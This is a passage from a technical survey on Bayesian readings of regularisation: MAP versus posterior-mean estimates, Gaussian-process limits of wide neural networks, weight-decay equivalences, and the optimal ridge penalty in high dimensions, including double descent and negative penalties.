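For example, suppose that w is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 2. The posterior mean is tanh(y/2), so a measurement of 1 gives 0.46. The matching penalty is finite only between −1 and 1, where its derivative is 2 artanh(w) − w, and it is smallest at zero. Someone who read this penalty as a negative log prior would conclude that the modeller expects w to be near zero. The posterior peak under that prior equals the original posterior mean for every measurement, even though the two priors represent nearly opposite beliefs.

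The lasso estimate cannot be a posterior mean in this setting, because a posterior mean changes whenever the measurement changes, and the lasso returns zero for a range of measurements.

Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, extended the result to linear problems such as regression, where the noise may also be correlated. Polson and Sun's version of Tweedie's formula for regression requires XᵀX to be invertible, which rules out models with more weights than data points. Gribonval and Nikolova showed that, for a single weight with additive noise, every prior has such a penalty only if the logarithm of the noise density is concave. For several weights, additive noise must be Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

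Even with Gaussian noise, the penalty usually depends on the noise level. A prior's negative logarithm stays the same when measurements become more precise, so a peak needs only a new balance between fit and penalty. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, asked whether posterior means have the same property. They do not for any prior confined to a bounded region, unless it puts all its probability on one point. For the prior on −1 and 1, dividing the penalty by σ² leaves

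½[(1 + w) log(1 + w) + (1 − w) log(1 − w)] − w²/2σ²

and the last term still contains the noise variance. Liu also proved that if a single penalty gives the posterior mean at every noise level, the prior must be Gaussian. The practical cost of ignoring this can be small. In the two-valued example, using the penalty for variance 2 when the variance is 3 raises the mean squared error by 0.0026, although the weight itself has a variance of 1.

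### Costs that favour the peak

The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, but people may care about other errors. Gribonval and Nikolova describe a result by Burger and Lucka, who found a cost that the peak minimises on average when the penalty φ is convex and differentiable. With φ in the units of the squared-error loss, the cost of estimating ŵ when the truth is w is

½‖X(ŵ − w)‖² + φ(ŵ) − φ(w) − ∇φ(w)ᵀ(ŵ − w)

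The last three terms measure how far the penalty at ŵ lies above its tangent at w. Under this cost the peak is a proper Bayesian estimate, but the cost depends on the prior. Gribonval and Nikolova object that it is more natural to choose the task first and the beliefs separately. For a ridge penalty these three terms reduce to ½λ‖ŵ − w‖², so the whole cost is a squared error and the posterior mean also minimises its expected value.

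In some problems the posterior mean is a worse choice than the peak. In phase unwrapping, the goal is to recover an angle, and adding a full turn makes no difference. The posterior can have several equally good peaks a full turn apart, and their average may be a wrong angle.

### Rewriting the parameter

A peak also depends on the scale on which the modeller writes the parameter. Take a positive quantity θ, such as a variance, and suppose that log θ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of log θ is highest at 0, where θ = 1. To get the density of θ itself, we divide by θ, because a fixed step in log θ covers a wider range of θ when θ is large:

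p(θ) ∝ (1/θ) exp(−½(log θ)²)

The logarithm of this density is −log θ − ½(log θ)². Its derivative with respect to log θ is zero at log θ = −1, so the density peaks at θ = 1/e, or about 0.37. Both densities describe the same beliefs, and the median is at θ = 1 on either scale.

In general, the density of g(w) equals the density of w divided by |g′(w)|. If g is linear, the divisor is constant and the peak stays in the same place. Any other smooth change of scale can move it, as happened when the slope w became eʷ. Gribonval and Nikolova consider this dependence on scale a more convincing objection to MAP estimation than the fact that its estimates do not follow the prior distribution. They point out that posterior means do not follow it either.

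The posterior mean also depends on the choice of scale, since the mean of θ is 1.65 and the exponential of the mean of log θ is 1. But these are means of different quantities, θ and log θ. A prediction averaged over the posterior is the same whether the modeller writes the posterior for θ or for log θ.

### Distance from the peak to the bulk

If 10,000 independent weights each have a standard Gaussian distribution, their joint density is highest when every weight is zero. The squared length of the weight vector is a sum of 10,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141. The length is therefore about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The probability of a length below 90 is less than 10⁻⁴⁴.

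The density at zero is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the density at a typical draw. But probability is density times volume, and the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹⁹. The product of r⁹⁹⁹⁹ and exp(−r²/2) peaks very close to r = 100. The Laplace posterior in the table has the same problem when all the true weights are zero. Its peak is usually at exactly zero, while its draws lie about 33 from zero.

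How much this matters depends on what the modeller computes. For an input vector of length 1, a linear prediction from a random draw has mean zero and standard deviation 1, even though the draw is 100 away from the peak. Almost all of that distance is in directions that don't affect the prediction. But the squared length of the weights is zero at the peak and averages 10,000 over random draws.

### What the Gaussian linear case escapes

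In linear regression with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian prior and known variances, the peak and mean don't conflict, because the posterior is Gaussian and predictions are linear in the weights. The ridge penalty therefore implies the same prior whether the modeller reads the fit as the posterior's peak or its mean, and that prior doesn't change with the noise level.

A Gaussian posterior only partly avoids the problem that the peak depends on how the weights are expressed. Rotating or rescaling the weights keeps the posterior Gaussian and moves its peak consistently, but replacing w with eʷ does not. Most of the probability also still lies at a distance from the peak, although this does not affect the average of a linear prediction.

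The Gaussian prior is unsuitable for sparse weights, even though its posterior has the same peak and mean. Ridge shrinks all 10,000 measurements in the table by the same fraction. When ten true weights are 10 and the rest are zero, even the best fraction leaves a squared error of 909, compared with 194 for the lasso. The posterior mean equals the ridge estimate, so it has the same error.

The main protection does not apply to neural networks, because their outputs are not linear in the weights. A zero-centred Gaussian prior peaks where every weight is zero, which makes the network's output the same for all inputs, but a typical draw from that prior gives outputs that vary with the input.

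## Wide networks and priors over functions, 1996 to 2026

Drawing a network's weights from a Gaussian prior gives a random function, so we can judge the prior by the functions it produces. Radford Neal did this for very wide networks in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996). He found that the prior on the output weights has to depend on the network's width, and that with the right dependence the random functions become a Gaussian process.

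### Why the output weights must shrink

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ φ(uⱼ·x)

Unit j has a vector of input weights uⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. The input x includes a constant 1, so uⱼ also contains the unit's bias. The activation function φ will be the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish on average and the variances add:

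Var f(x) = N × Var(v) × E[φ(u·x)²]

If each output weight has a fixed variance, typical outputs grow as √N, where N is the number of hidden units. Neal therefore gave each output weight a variance of s²/N, where s² does not depend on N. The prior precision is then N/s², so the matching penalty on the output weights grows in proportion to N. The input weights keep a fixed variance τ².

The output is now a sum of N independent terms, each with a variance proportional to 1/N. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows, and so do the outputs at any finite set of inputs taken together. The limit is a Gaussian process with kernel

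k(x, x′) = s² E[φ(u·x) φ(u·x′)]

An output bias would add its own prior variance. For ReLU units the average has a closed form, in which θ is the angle between the two input vectors:

k(x, x′) = (s²τ²/2π) ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

The two prior scales enter only through their product, sτ.

With s²τ² = 2 and the noise variance still 0.25, the prior variance of the function at x is 1 + x². Given the three labels 0.7, 2.4 and 2.9 at x = −1, 0 and 1, the posterior mean follows from the same formula as kernel ridge regression. At x = 3 the posterior mean is 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the true line gives 5. The two values are close partly by luck and partly because this prior favours functions that are nearly straight far from the origin.

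### Deeper networks and the posterior

In 2018 two groups, led by Alexander Matthews and Jaehoon Lee, extended Neal's result to networks with several hidden layers. The weights in every layer after the first need a prior variance inversely proportional to the number of units feeding into that layer. The kernel can then be computed one layer at a time. If the inputs to one layer's units have covariance k, the inputs to the next layer's units have covariance s² E[φ(g)φ(g′)], where g and g′ are Gaussian with covariance k. In the example, with s² = 2 in each layer and no biases in the second, the function values at x = −1 and x = 1 have a prior correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.49 with two.

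These results concern the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior over functions converges too. Let ℓ be the likelihood as a function of the network's outputs. The posterior average of any quantity h is

E[hℓ] / E[ℓ]

with both averages taken over the prior. If h and ℓ are bounded and continuous, both averages converge whenever the prior does. The proof also requires that the likelihood does not change with width and that its average under the limiting prior is positive. The posterior mean of the output is not a bounded quantity, so it needs a further condition, that the average size of the output converges under the prior.

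Hron and colleagues checked the result by drawing two million networks from the prior at each of four widths, from 1 to 1,000, and keeping each with a probability given by its likelihood. This left between 3,187 and 8,596 networks at each width. Their mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process as the width increased.

Both limits assume a fixed data set. When the number of examples grows with the width, the central limit argument fails, and Pacelli and colleagues obtained a different kind of process. Similarly, *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) points out that random fluctuations accumulate over the layers when depth and width grow together, so the fixed layer-by-layer formula is inadequate.

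### An L2 penalty on weights is an L1 penalty on units

The minimum of the penalised loss behaves differently from the posterior mean. Consider one ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the penalty. For a fixed product uv,

½(u² + v²) ≥ |uv|

with equality when the two weights have the same size. Weights of 4 and 1 cost 8.5, while weights of 2 and 2 give the same function for 4. Any minimiser balances the two, so the unit costs |uv|. With several inputs it costs ‖u‖|v|, and the penalty for the whole network becomes

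λ Σ ‖uⱼ‖ |vⱼ|

This is the lasso penalty applied to the strengths of the units. Savarese, Evron and colleagues proved the equivalence for networks with unpenalised biases in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), building on work by Neyshabur and colleagues. Parhi and Nowak extended it to deeper networks in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) and noted that a stronger penalty leaves more weights at zero. *PathProx* (2022) turned the equivalence into a training algorithm that works directly with the products, where the corner in the penalty that produces the zeros is visible.

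For a function of one input, Savarese and colleagues found the exact cost of the cheapest network that computes it, if width is unlimited and the biases are free. It is the larger of two quantities:

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|

Here the penalty uses the absolute value of the second derivative, where the smoothing spline uses its square, so a sharp bend is penalized no more than a gradual one with the same total change of slope. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) derived the corresponding penalty for functions of several inputs in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*.

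The cheapest function need not be unique. Writing [z]₊ for the ReLU of z, these two networks both fit the three labels exactly:

2.9 − 1.2[−x]₊ − 0.5[1 − x]₊

1.9 + 0.5[x + 1]₊ − 1.2[−x]₊

Both networks have two units and a penalty of 1.7, the lowest possible for an exact fit, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer either. At x = 3, however, the first predicts 2.9 and the second 3.9. Savarese and colleagues also saw this in training, when networks with 20 and 100 units fitted ten points with the same minimal penalty but different curves.

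### Where the peak and the mean part ways

Neal's scaling changes the strength of this L1-type penalty. The negative log prior is, up to a constant,

Σ (‖uⱼ‖²/2τ² + N vⱼ²/2s²) ≥ (√N/sτ) Σ ‖uⱼ‖ |vⱼ|

and balancing the weights again gives equality. Multiplying the negative log posterior by σ² shows that the MAP function minimises

L + (σ²√N/sτ) Σ ‖uⱼ‖ |vⱼ|

where L is half the summed squared error. The penalty on a given function therefore grows as √N while the data stay the same, and an L1-type penalty produces an exact zero at a finite strength. The MAP function is zero everywhere once

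σ²√N/sτ ≥ the largest value of |Σ yᵢ φ(u·xᵢ)| over all u of length 1

For the three labels, the right-hand side is 6.39, so with s²τ² = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the MAP function becomes zero everywhere when the network reaches 1,307 units. It then predicts 0 at x = 3, while the posterior mean there tends to 4.90.

Both estimates can be calculated at several widths for a smaller case with one training example (x = 1, label 2), no biases, and the same prior scales and noise. The MAP prediction at x = 1 is 2 − 0.177√N until it reaches zero at 128 units. Averaging numerically over the hidden weights gives the posterior mean.

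| Hidden units | MAP prediction | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.60 |

The peak collapses because its location depends on density and not on volume. With 1,307 units in the three-point example, moving all the input weights from typical values to zero raises the log prior density by about 1,307, while giving up the fit lowers the log likelihood by only 29. If we fix the input weights at random draws and optimise only the output weights, the problem becomes ridge regression on N random features. Its solution tends to the Gaussian process prediction as N grows, so the collapse comes from maximising over the hidden layer as well.

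The derivation assumes one hidden layer of ReLU units, independent Gaussian priors centred at zero, a fixed data set, a fixed noise variance and a global minimum of the penalised loss. It treats the hidden biases as input weights with the same prior. If the output bias were unpenalised, the result would be a constant function equal to the average label instead of zero. Training that stops early may end far from the global minimum.

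Most people use one λ for both layers at every width instead of multiplying the output penalty by N. The MAP function then stops changing once the network has slightly more units than training examples, but the matching prior gives outputs whose variance grows with N. A user can keep either the penalised fit or the prior over functions steady as the network widens, but not both. In the one-point example with a fixed variance of 2 for the output weights, the MAP prediction is 1.82 at every width, while the prior standard deviation of the output at 1,000 units is about 32.

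### Experiments with width at a fixed penalty

Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, trained networks of increasing width with the L2 strength held fixed. For MNIST handwritten digits, they used two hidden layers and divided each layer's outputs by the square root of its width. This moves Neal's scaling from the prior into the network and leaves the MAP function unchanged. The L2 strengths ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which for 50,000 examples correspond to prior variances from 2 to 2,000. At the larger strengths, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 and then fell, while at the smaller strengths wider networks tended to do better. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with a strength of 10⁻⁴ were most accurate at widths between 500 and 1,000.

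They attribute the decline to a loss of feature learning, which Neal had already called a "disappointing" aspect of the Gaussian limit. For a given set of hidden weights, the network is a Gaussian process with kernel

(s²/N) Σ φ(uⱼ·x) φ(uⱼ·x′)

In a narrow network this kernel varies a lot between draws, and the posterior gives higher probability to hidden weights whose kernel fits the data. As N grows, the kernel converges to its mean, and the data can no longer change it. In the one-point example the kernel has mean 1 and variance 5/N.

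Their best evidence for this explanation comes from sampling the full posterior of networks with one hidden layer on six regression problems with at most 1,000 examples. Test likelihood was usually best with 8 to 16 hidden units and declined beyond that. The kernels in the posterior also fitted the training data less well as width increased.

The explanation is less certain for the optimised networks. Pleiss and Cunningham expected their theory to carry over because L2 training is MAP estimation, but the MAP function and the posterior have different limits. The growing penalty could produce the same decline. With two hidden layers and no biases, the squared weights must grow as N^(2/3) to keep the function fixed as width N increases, because the two scalings divide the output by N and the three layers of weights share the growth needed to offset this. This would also explain why the decline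 appeared at strong penalties and not weak ones. The experiments do not separate the two causes.

### Heavy tails in deep layers

At a finite width, the units of a deep network are not Gaussian. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied networks with a fixed Gaussian prior on every weight. A unit in the first layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so before the activation it is Gaussian. Each further layer multiplies by another Gaussian weight, and products of Gaussians take extreme values more often. They proved that for a unit U in layer ℓ, the tail probability falls roughly as

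P(|U| ≥ t) ≈ exp(−t^(2/ℓ)/K)

for some constant K. The result covers ReLU and other activations that grow linearly in at least one direction, but not bounded ones. In a simulated network of 100 layers, 100,000 draws from the prior showed tails that became heavier with depth.

The exponent can be read as a negative log prior on the units, which gives a squared penalty in the first layer, an absolute-value penalty in the second and, in layer ℓ, a penalty on the unit's absolute value raised to the power 2/ℓ. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) reached the same exponent by minimisation, showing that weight decay in a network of parallel L-layer subnetworks acts as a sparsity penalty on the subnetworks' strengths raised to the power 2/L. This result describes the penalised fit, whereas Vladimirova and colleagues describe the tails of each unit taken alone. The dependence between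 units remained an open question.

A network's output can have heavy tails at every finite width and still converge to Neal's Gaussian limit, because the probability in the tails shrinks as the layer widens. Excess kurtosis, one measure of tail weight, is zero for a Gaussian. For the output of the one-point network with N hidden units it is 15/N, so it falls from 15 with one unit to 0.15 with a hundred.

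### Priors with other limits

Neal's limit requires each unit's contribution to be small. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, considered output weights with unbounded variance, for which the central limit theorem fails. A few very large weights can then dominate the sum, however many units there are. Under suitable conditions, the limit is an α-stable process, a heavy-tailed relative of the Gaussian process. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) extended this work to deep networks.

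In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) gave each hidden unit a random variance that all its outgoing weights share. If the sum of these variances over a layer converges to a random quantity as the layer widens, the network converges to a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. Setting every variance to 1/N, where N is the layer's width, recovers Neal's case. They proved that, with Gaussian noise, the posterior is also a mixture in the limit if the random covariance matrix at the training inputs is invertible. They also gave conditions under which the matrix is invertible.

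The mixture avoids two defects of the Gaussian limit. With independent Gaussian weights, a network's outputs become independent in the limit even though they share every hidden unit. Shared variances keep the outputs dependent. The mixture also lets the data change the kernel, because the posterior gives more weight to kernels that make the labels more probable. How much the kernel can change depends on the prior. Apollonio and colleagues cite a result in which the last layer and the noise have an inverse-gamma variance and the limit is a Student's t process. In that case, the data can rescale the kernel but cannot change its shape.

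### Redundant units and the shape of the posterior

The limits provide little information about individual weights in a network of ordinary size. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) examined these weights directly in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, using theory and unusually long sampling runs.

The first example is a linear network with M hidden units and one input, f(x) = Σ uⱼvⱼx, which uses 2M weights to represent a single slope β. With one unit and a weak prior, the posterior follows the two branches of the curve uv = β, as in the earlier network with output w₁w₂. With more units, the posterior for each unit's pair of weights spreads out and its peaks move towards zero. If the data fix the slope exactly, each product uⱼvⱼ must average β/M by symmetry. Every weight still has a mean of zero, so the covariance between a unit's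 two weights is also β/M. With a slope of 1 and 100 units, this covariance is only 0.01 and each weight's variance is close to its prior value, so the individual weights look almost as they did before training, although together they determine the slope exactly.

Kobialka and colleagues describe how redundant units in a ReLU network can together compute the same function as one unit. A unit with incoming and outgoing weights (2, 2) can split into two copies with weights (1.2, 1.2) and (1.6, 1.6). The products still add up to 4 and the squared weights to 8, so neither the fit nor the prior density changes. In general, copy m can take any share ρₘ of the squared length, provided that the shares add up to one, which gives a continuous surface of equally probable networks. For a unit with p inputs, they derive a symmetric Dirichlet distribution for the shares near this surface, with parameter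 (p + 1)/2, so the shares become more even as p grows. The average size of each copy's weights falls as one over the square root of the number of copies.

This derivation applies only near the networks of minimum norm and assumes some regularity of the surface that they did not verify for specific networks. They consider it plausible that the posterior puts substantial probability there, but the linear example suggests otherwise. With 100 units, a slope of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the shortest exact fit has a squared length of 2, while the average over exact fits is about 198. The copies therefore describe the neighbourhood of the peak better than they describe typical draws.

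A balance result for the full posterior doesn't have this limitation. For any density proportional to exp(−U) that falls off fast enough, integration by parts gives E[w ∂U/∂w] = 1 for each weight w. Summing over the d weights in layer W, with prior variance τ², gives

E‖W‖²/τ² = d − E[W·∇ℓ]

where ℓ is now the negative log-likelihood and the gradient is with respect to W. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by that constant. The term W·∇ℓ is therefore the same for every layer. So the data change every layer's expected squared length by the same amount, measured in units of its prior variance. If they raise an output layer of 100 weights from 100 to 150, they raise a hidden layer of 10,000 weights from 10,000 to 10,050. The average squared weight rises by half in the small layer and by 0.5% in the large one. At the posterior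 peak, by contrast, every layer has the same squared length in these units.

Kobialka and colleagues use the term prior conformity for the tendency of weights to keep their prior distribution. They explain it with a Gaussian approximation around a good fit. In this approximation, the posterior variance equals the prior variance along any direction in which small weight changes leave the training outputs unchanged, as in linear regression with more weights than examples.

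To see whether real posteriors look like this, they ran 10,000 independent chains on airfoil noise measurements and collected 10 million samples from a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. A similar run on radar data used 8,000 chains and 8 million samples. The distributions of weights between hidden layers were close to the prior, while those of weights in the input and output layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. A much smaller network showed clearly separated patterns even with 8 million samples.

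Prediction needed far fewer samples. The predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains and improved only slowly afterwards. On the airfoil data, ten chains had a root mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for 125 separately optimised networks that took about the same computing time. In a smaller comparison on bicycle rentals, however, ten optimised networks had a slightly lower error than sampling (0.253 against 0.262) but a worse predictive score.

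### Whether weight priors mean anything

Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, make the common complaint that priors on network weights are rarely meaningful. A modeller may know that a function is smooth or periodic, but it is hard to express this as a distribution for one weight among thousands. They also point out that in Neal's limit the activation function determines the kernel, so changing the weights' variance gives little control over what kind of function the prior favours.

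Their alternative starts from a Gaussian process that the modeller understands and gives the weights a density that depends on the network's function f:

p(weights) ∝ exp(−½⟨f, S⁻¹f⟩)

Here S is the covariance operator of the chosen process, so the exponent is the process's penalty on functions. The match is approximate because the probability of a function also depends on how many weight settings produce it. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves this density unchanged, so the density's integral over all the weights is infinite. A proper prior then needs a different activation function or an additional term on the weights.

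The complaint holds for single weights but not for the prior as a whole. In the three-point example, setting s²τ² = 2 gives the function at x a prior variance of 1 + x² and determines how its values at different inputs vary together. A modeller can check both by drawing functions from the prior. The separate values of s and τ have no such meaning, because any pair with the same product gives the same prior over functions.

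Kobialka and colleagues see prior conformity as a reason to take weight priors seriously, since it lets a modeller anticipate how the weights will be distributed after training. They also found intricate correlations between the sampled weights, which shows that the data affect the posterior even where the distributions of single weights resemble the prior. But this resemblance does not show that the prior was well chosen, because a redundant weight keeps its prior variance whether that variance is 0.1 or 10. The choice of variance can still change how much predictions vary at new inputs, as it did in linear regression.

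## Ridge regression with more weights than data, 2015 to 2026

When a model has more weights than training examples, the data cannot determine the weights in every direction of weight space, and the prior or penalty determines the rest. The effect on prediction error is hard to calculate for networks, but since 2015 statisticians have derived exact formulas for ridge regression. These formulas apply to problems where the number of weights p and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio p/n. They bear on whether the penalty that predicts best is the one implied by the true distribution of the weights, which the three-point line example left open.

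### The best penalty for randomly drawn weights

Hoerl and Kennard's error formula treats the true weights as fixed. If they are instead independent draws with mean zero and variance τ², the average squared error along the singular direction vⱼ is

(λ²τ² + σ²dⱼ²)/(dⱼ² + λ)²

and its derivative with respect to λ is

2dⱼ²(λτ² − σ²)/(dⱼ² + λ)³

As in the one-weight case, each error is smallest at λ = σ²/τ², whatever the value of dⱼ and whether or not the weights are Gaussian. Prediction error at new inputs is a weighted sum of these errors, so the same λ minimises it, whatever the variances and correlations of the features.

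Let r² be the expected squared length of the true weight vector. Since r² = pτ², the best strength is λ = pσ²/r². Software that averages the loss over examples uses the coefficient c = λ/n, for which the best value is

c = (p/n)σ²/r²

Dobriban and Wager (2015) derived this optimum in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* for noise of variance 1. Its form differs from σ²/τ² only because it applies to the averaged loss and uses the weights' total squared length instead of the variance of each weight. With n = 100, p = 200, σ² = 1 and r² = 4, each weight has a prior variance of 4/200 = 0.02, so the best λ is 1/0.02 = 50 and the best c is 50/100 = 0.5.

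The derivation above works at any size. Dobriban and Wager showed that, for almost every draw of the inputs, the error converges to a fixed limit as n and p grow, and they gave a formula for that limit. The formula was already accurate in simulations with about 20 examples.

The weights do not have to be random if the features are independent with equal variances. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) showed that the limiting error then depends on the true weights only through their length. A vector with one weight of 2 and 199 zeros has r² = 4, so its best λ is also 50. Yet a Gaussian with variance 0.02 describes those weights poorly, since a weight of 2 is about 14 standard deviations from zero. One can therefore infer the average squared weight from the best penalty, but nothing else about the distribution.

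Hastie and colleagues also proved that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same limiting error as the best λ when features and weights are both isotropic (the same in every direction). In that case, the chosen λ is at or very near the ratio a Bayesian would compute from the true variances.

### The error peak at p = n

As λ goes to zero, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares if p < n, and picks the shortest exact fit if p > n. For independent features with variance 1, Hastie and colleagues give the limiting excess error, meaning the expected squared distance between the prediction and the noise-free label:

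σ² p/(n − p) if p < n

r²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n) if p > n

The term with r² arises because n examples cover only n of the p directions. The shortest fit is zero in the other directions, so it misses the signal there. The two terms with σ² come from noise and grow without bound as p approaches n.

For n = 100, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the limiting formulas give these values. Predicting zero for every input would give an excess error of 4.

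| Weights p | Shortest or least-squares fit | Best λ | Ridge with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 9.00 | 22.5 | 1.40 |
| 100 | unbounded | 25 | 1.56 |
| 110 | 10.36 | 27.5 | 1.71 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 50 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 | 250 | 3.69 |

The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. With 90 weights, the smallest dⱼ² is about 0.26, so noise contributes a variance of 1/0.26, or 3.8, to the weight along that direction. A typical direction has dⱼ² near 100 and a variance near 0.01. With 200 weights, the smallest nonzero dⱼ² is about 17, and the largest noise variance is 0.06. Adding weights beyond p = n therefore makes the exact fit less sensitive to noise. The fall in error after the peak is called double descent.

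A ridge penalty of strength λ = σ²/τ² removes the peak. With this penalty, the error along vⱼ is σ²/(dⱼ² + λ), the posterior variance, which never exceeds the prior variance τ². The direction with a noise variance of 3.8 now has an error of 0.044. The total error over all directions is at most pτ² = r², the error of predicting zero.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for isotropic features, the error of optimally tuned ridge regression never rises as the training set grows. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, extended this kind of result to features with any covariance in the large-n limit, if the weights have equal prior variances. Without tuning, more data can increase the error. For the minimum-norm exact fit with 200 weights, going from 100 examples to 180 raises the limiting excess error from 3.0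 to 9.4.

Tuning the penalty cannot recover signal in directions that the examples never cover. Dobriban and Wager found that, as the signal becomes very strong, the error of tuned ridge approaches that of least squares if p < n, so the penalty no longer helps. If p > n, the error grows in proportion to the signal strength r². With isotropic features and twice as many weights as examples, half the signal stays unexplained however strong it is.

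They also found that accurate predictions do not imply accurate weights. Let P be the error on new labels, noise included, and E the summed squared error of the weights. For tuned ridge with σ² = 1,

1 − 1/P = (p/n)(1 − E/r²)

whatever the covariance of the features. In the example with 200 independent features, P is 3.56 and E is 2.56. If correlations between the features brought P down to 2, E would rise to 3. Correlated features make the label easier to predict because the inputs vary mostly in a few directions, but for the same reason the data reveal less about the individual weights.

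The table keeps r² fixed, so adding weights spreads the same signal over more of them. In practice, new features may carry new information, and features left out of the model act as noise. Hastie and colleagues treat this case for independent features. If a model's 200 features carry only half of a total signal of 4, the other half adds 2 to the noise variance of 1. The best λ is then 200 × 3/2 = 300. A user who knew the true variance of the observed weights, 0.01, and the variance of the label errors, 1, would set λ to 100. This penalty is too weak even though the prior is correct, because the likelihood leaves out the noise from the missing features.

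### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In every result so far, the best λ is positive when labels are noisy. In 2020 Dmitry Kobak, Jonathan Lomond and Benoit Sanchez reported real high-dimensional data sets for which no positive penalty improved on the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, and showed that the best λ could be negative. They explained this by an implicit ridge penalty created by low-variance features.

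Take 100 examples with one strong feature of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.001. The label is the strong feature plus noise of variance 1, so the true weights are 1 and 100,000 zeros. Let z be the vector of the strong feature's values and U the matrix of weak ones. The ridge formula inverts

XXᵀ + λI = zzᵀ + UUᵀ + λI

Each diagonal entry of UUᵀ is a sum of 100,000 squares that average 0.001, so it is close to 100. The off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.3. UUᵀ is therefore nearly 100 times the identity matrix, and the penalty on the strong feature is about 100 + λ.

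For a single weight of 1 and noise variance 1, the best penalty is σ²/w² = 1, so even λ = 0 is far too much. The sum of squares of the strong feature is about 100, and its weight shrinks by half. These are approximate results for several choices:

| Penalty | Total penalty on the strong feature | Average weight on it | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = pσ²/r² = 100,001 | 100,101 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
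| λ = 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| λ = −80 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| λ = 1, weak features removed | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A negative λ cancels part of the implicit penalty. Lowering λ much below −80 makes predictions worse, because the weak features then start to fit the noise strongly.

No Gaussian prior corresponds to a negative λ. With λ = −80, the function exp(−λ‖w‖²/2σ²) grows as the weights get larger, so its integral is infinite. Multiplying by the likelihood doesn't make the integral finite when p > n, because the likelihood is constant along p − n directions. The penalised loss has no minimum because it decreases without bound along those same directions. The ridge formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y still gives an answer as long as XXᵀ + λI has only positive eigenvalues, but that answer minimises the penalised loss only among weight vectors that are linear combinations of the training inputs. Even λ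 = 0 has no sensible interpretation as a prior when the labels are noisy, because σ²/τ² is zero only if the prior is infinitely wide.

Wu and Xu worked out when the best λ is negative. They split the prediction error into a variance, due to label noise, and a bias, due to shrinking or missing the signal. Raising λ always lowers the variance. Raising it from zero increases the bias if the squared weights tend to be larger along directions in which the features vary more, and reduces the bias if they tend to be smaller there. With little noise, the effect on the bias determines the sign of the best λ, but with enough noise, the effect on the variance makes it positive. When p < n, the best λ is never negative in their setting.

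With their error formula, we can vary the example with n = 100, p = 200 and r² = 4 by giving 50 features variance 5 and the other 150 variance 1.

| Location of the signal | Best λ without noise | Best λ with σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the 50 high-variance features | −16 | 8 |
| Spread evenly over all weights | 0 | 50 |
| Only on the 150 low-variance features | 19 | 197 |

The weight vector has the same length in all three rows, so pσ²/r² gives 50 for each row with noise, but that value is correct only for the middle row. In the bottom row the penalty helps even without noise, because the exact fit with the shortest weight vector attributes too much of the label to the high-variance features.

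Signal can naturally lie along high-variance directions. Hastie and colleagues describe a model in which a few hidden variables determine the label, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. The hidden variables move many features together, which creates a few directions of high variance, and the best weights lie along exactly those directions. The measurement noise acts as an extra ridge penalty, an argument they trace to Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995. When p was much larger than n, the best of the nonnegative penalties they tried was λ → 0, even though the labels were noisy.

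Dominic Richards and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by drawing the weights from a prior whose variance depends on the variance of the features. When the weights are concentrated on the directions in which the features vary most, the minimum-norm exact fit can be the best ridge fit at a moderate noise level. Under an isotropic prior, this happens only as the noise becomes negligible relative to the signal.

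### Matching the prior to the signal

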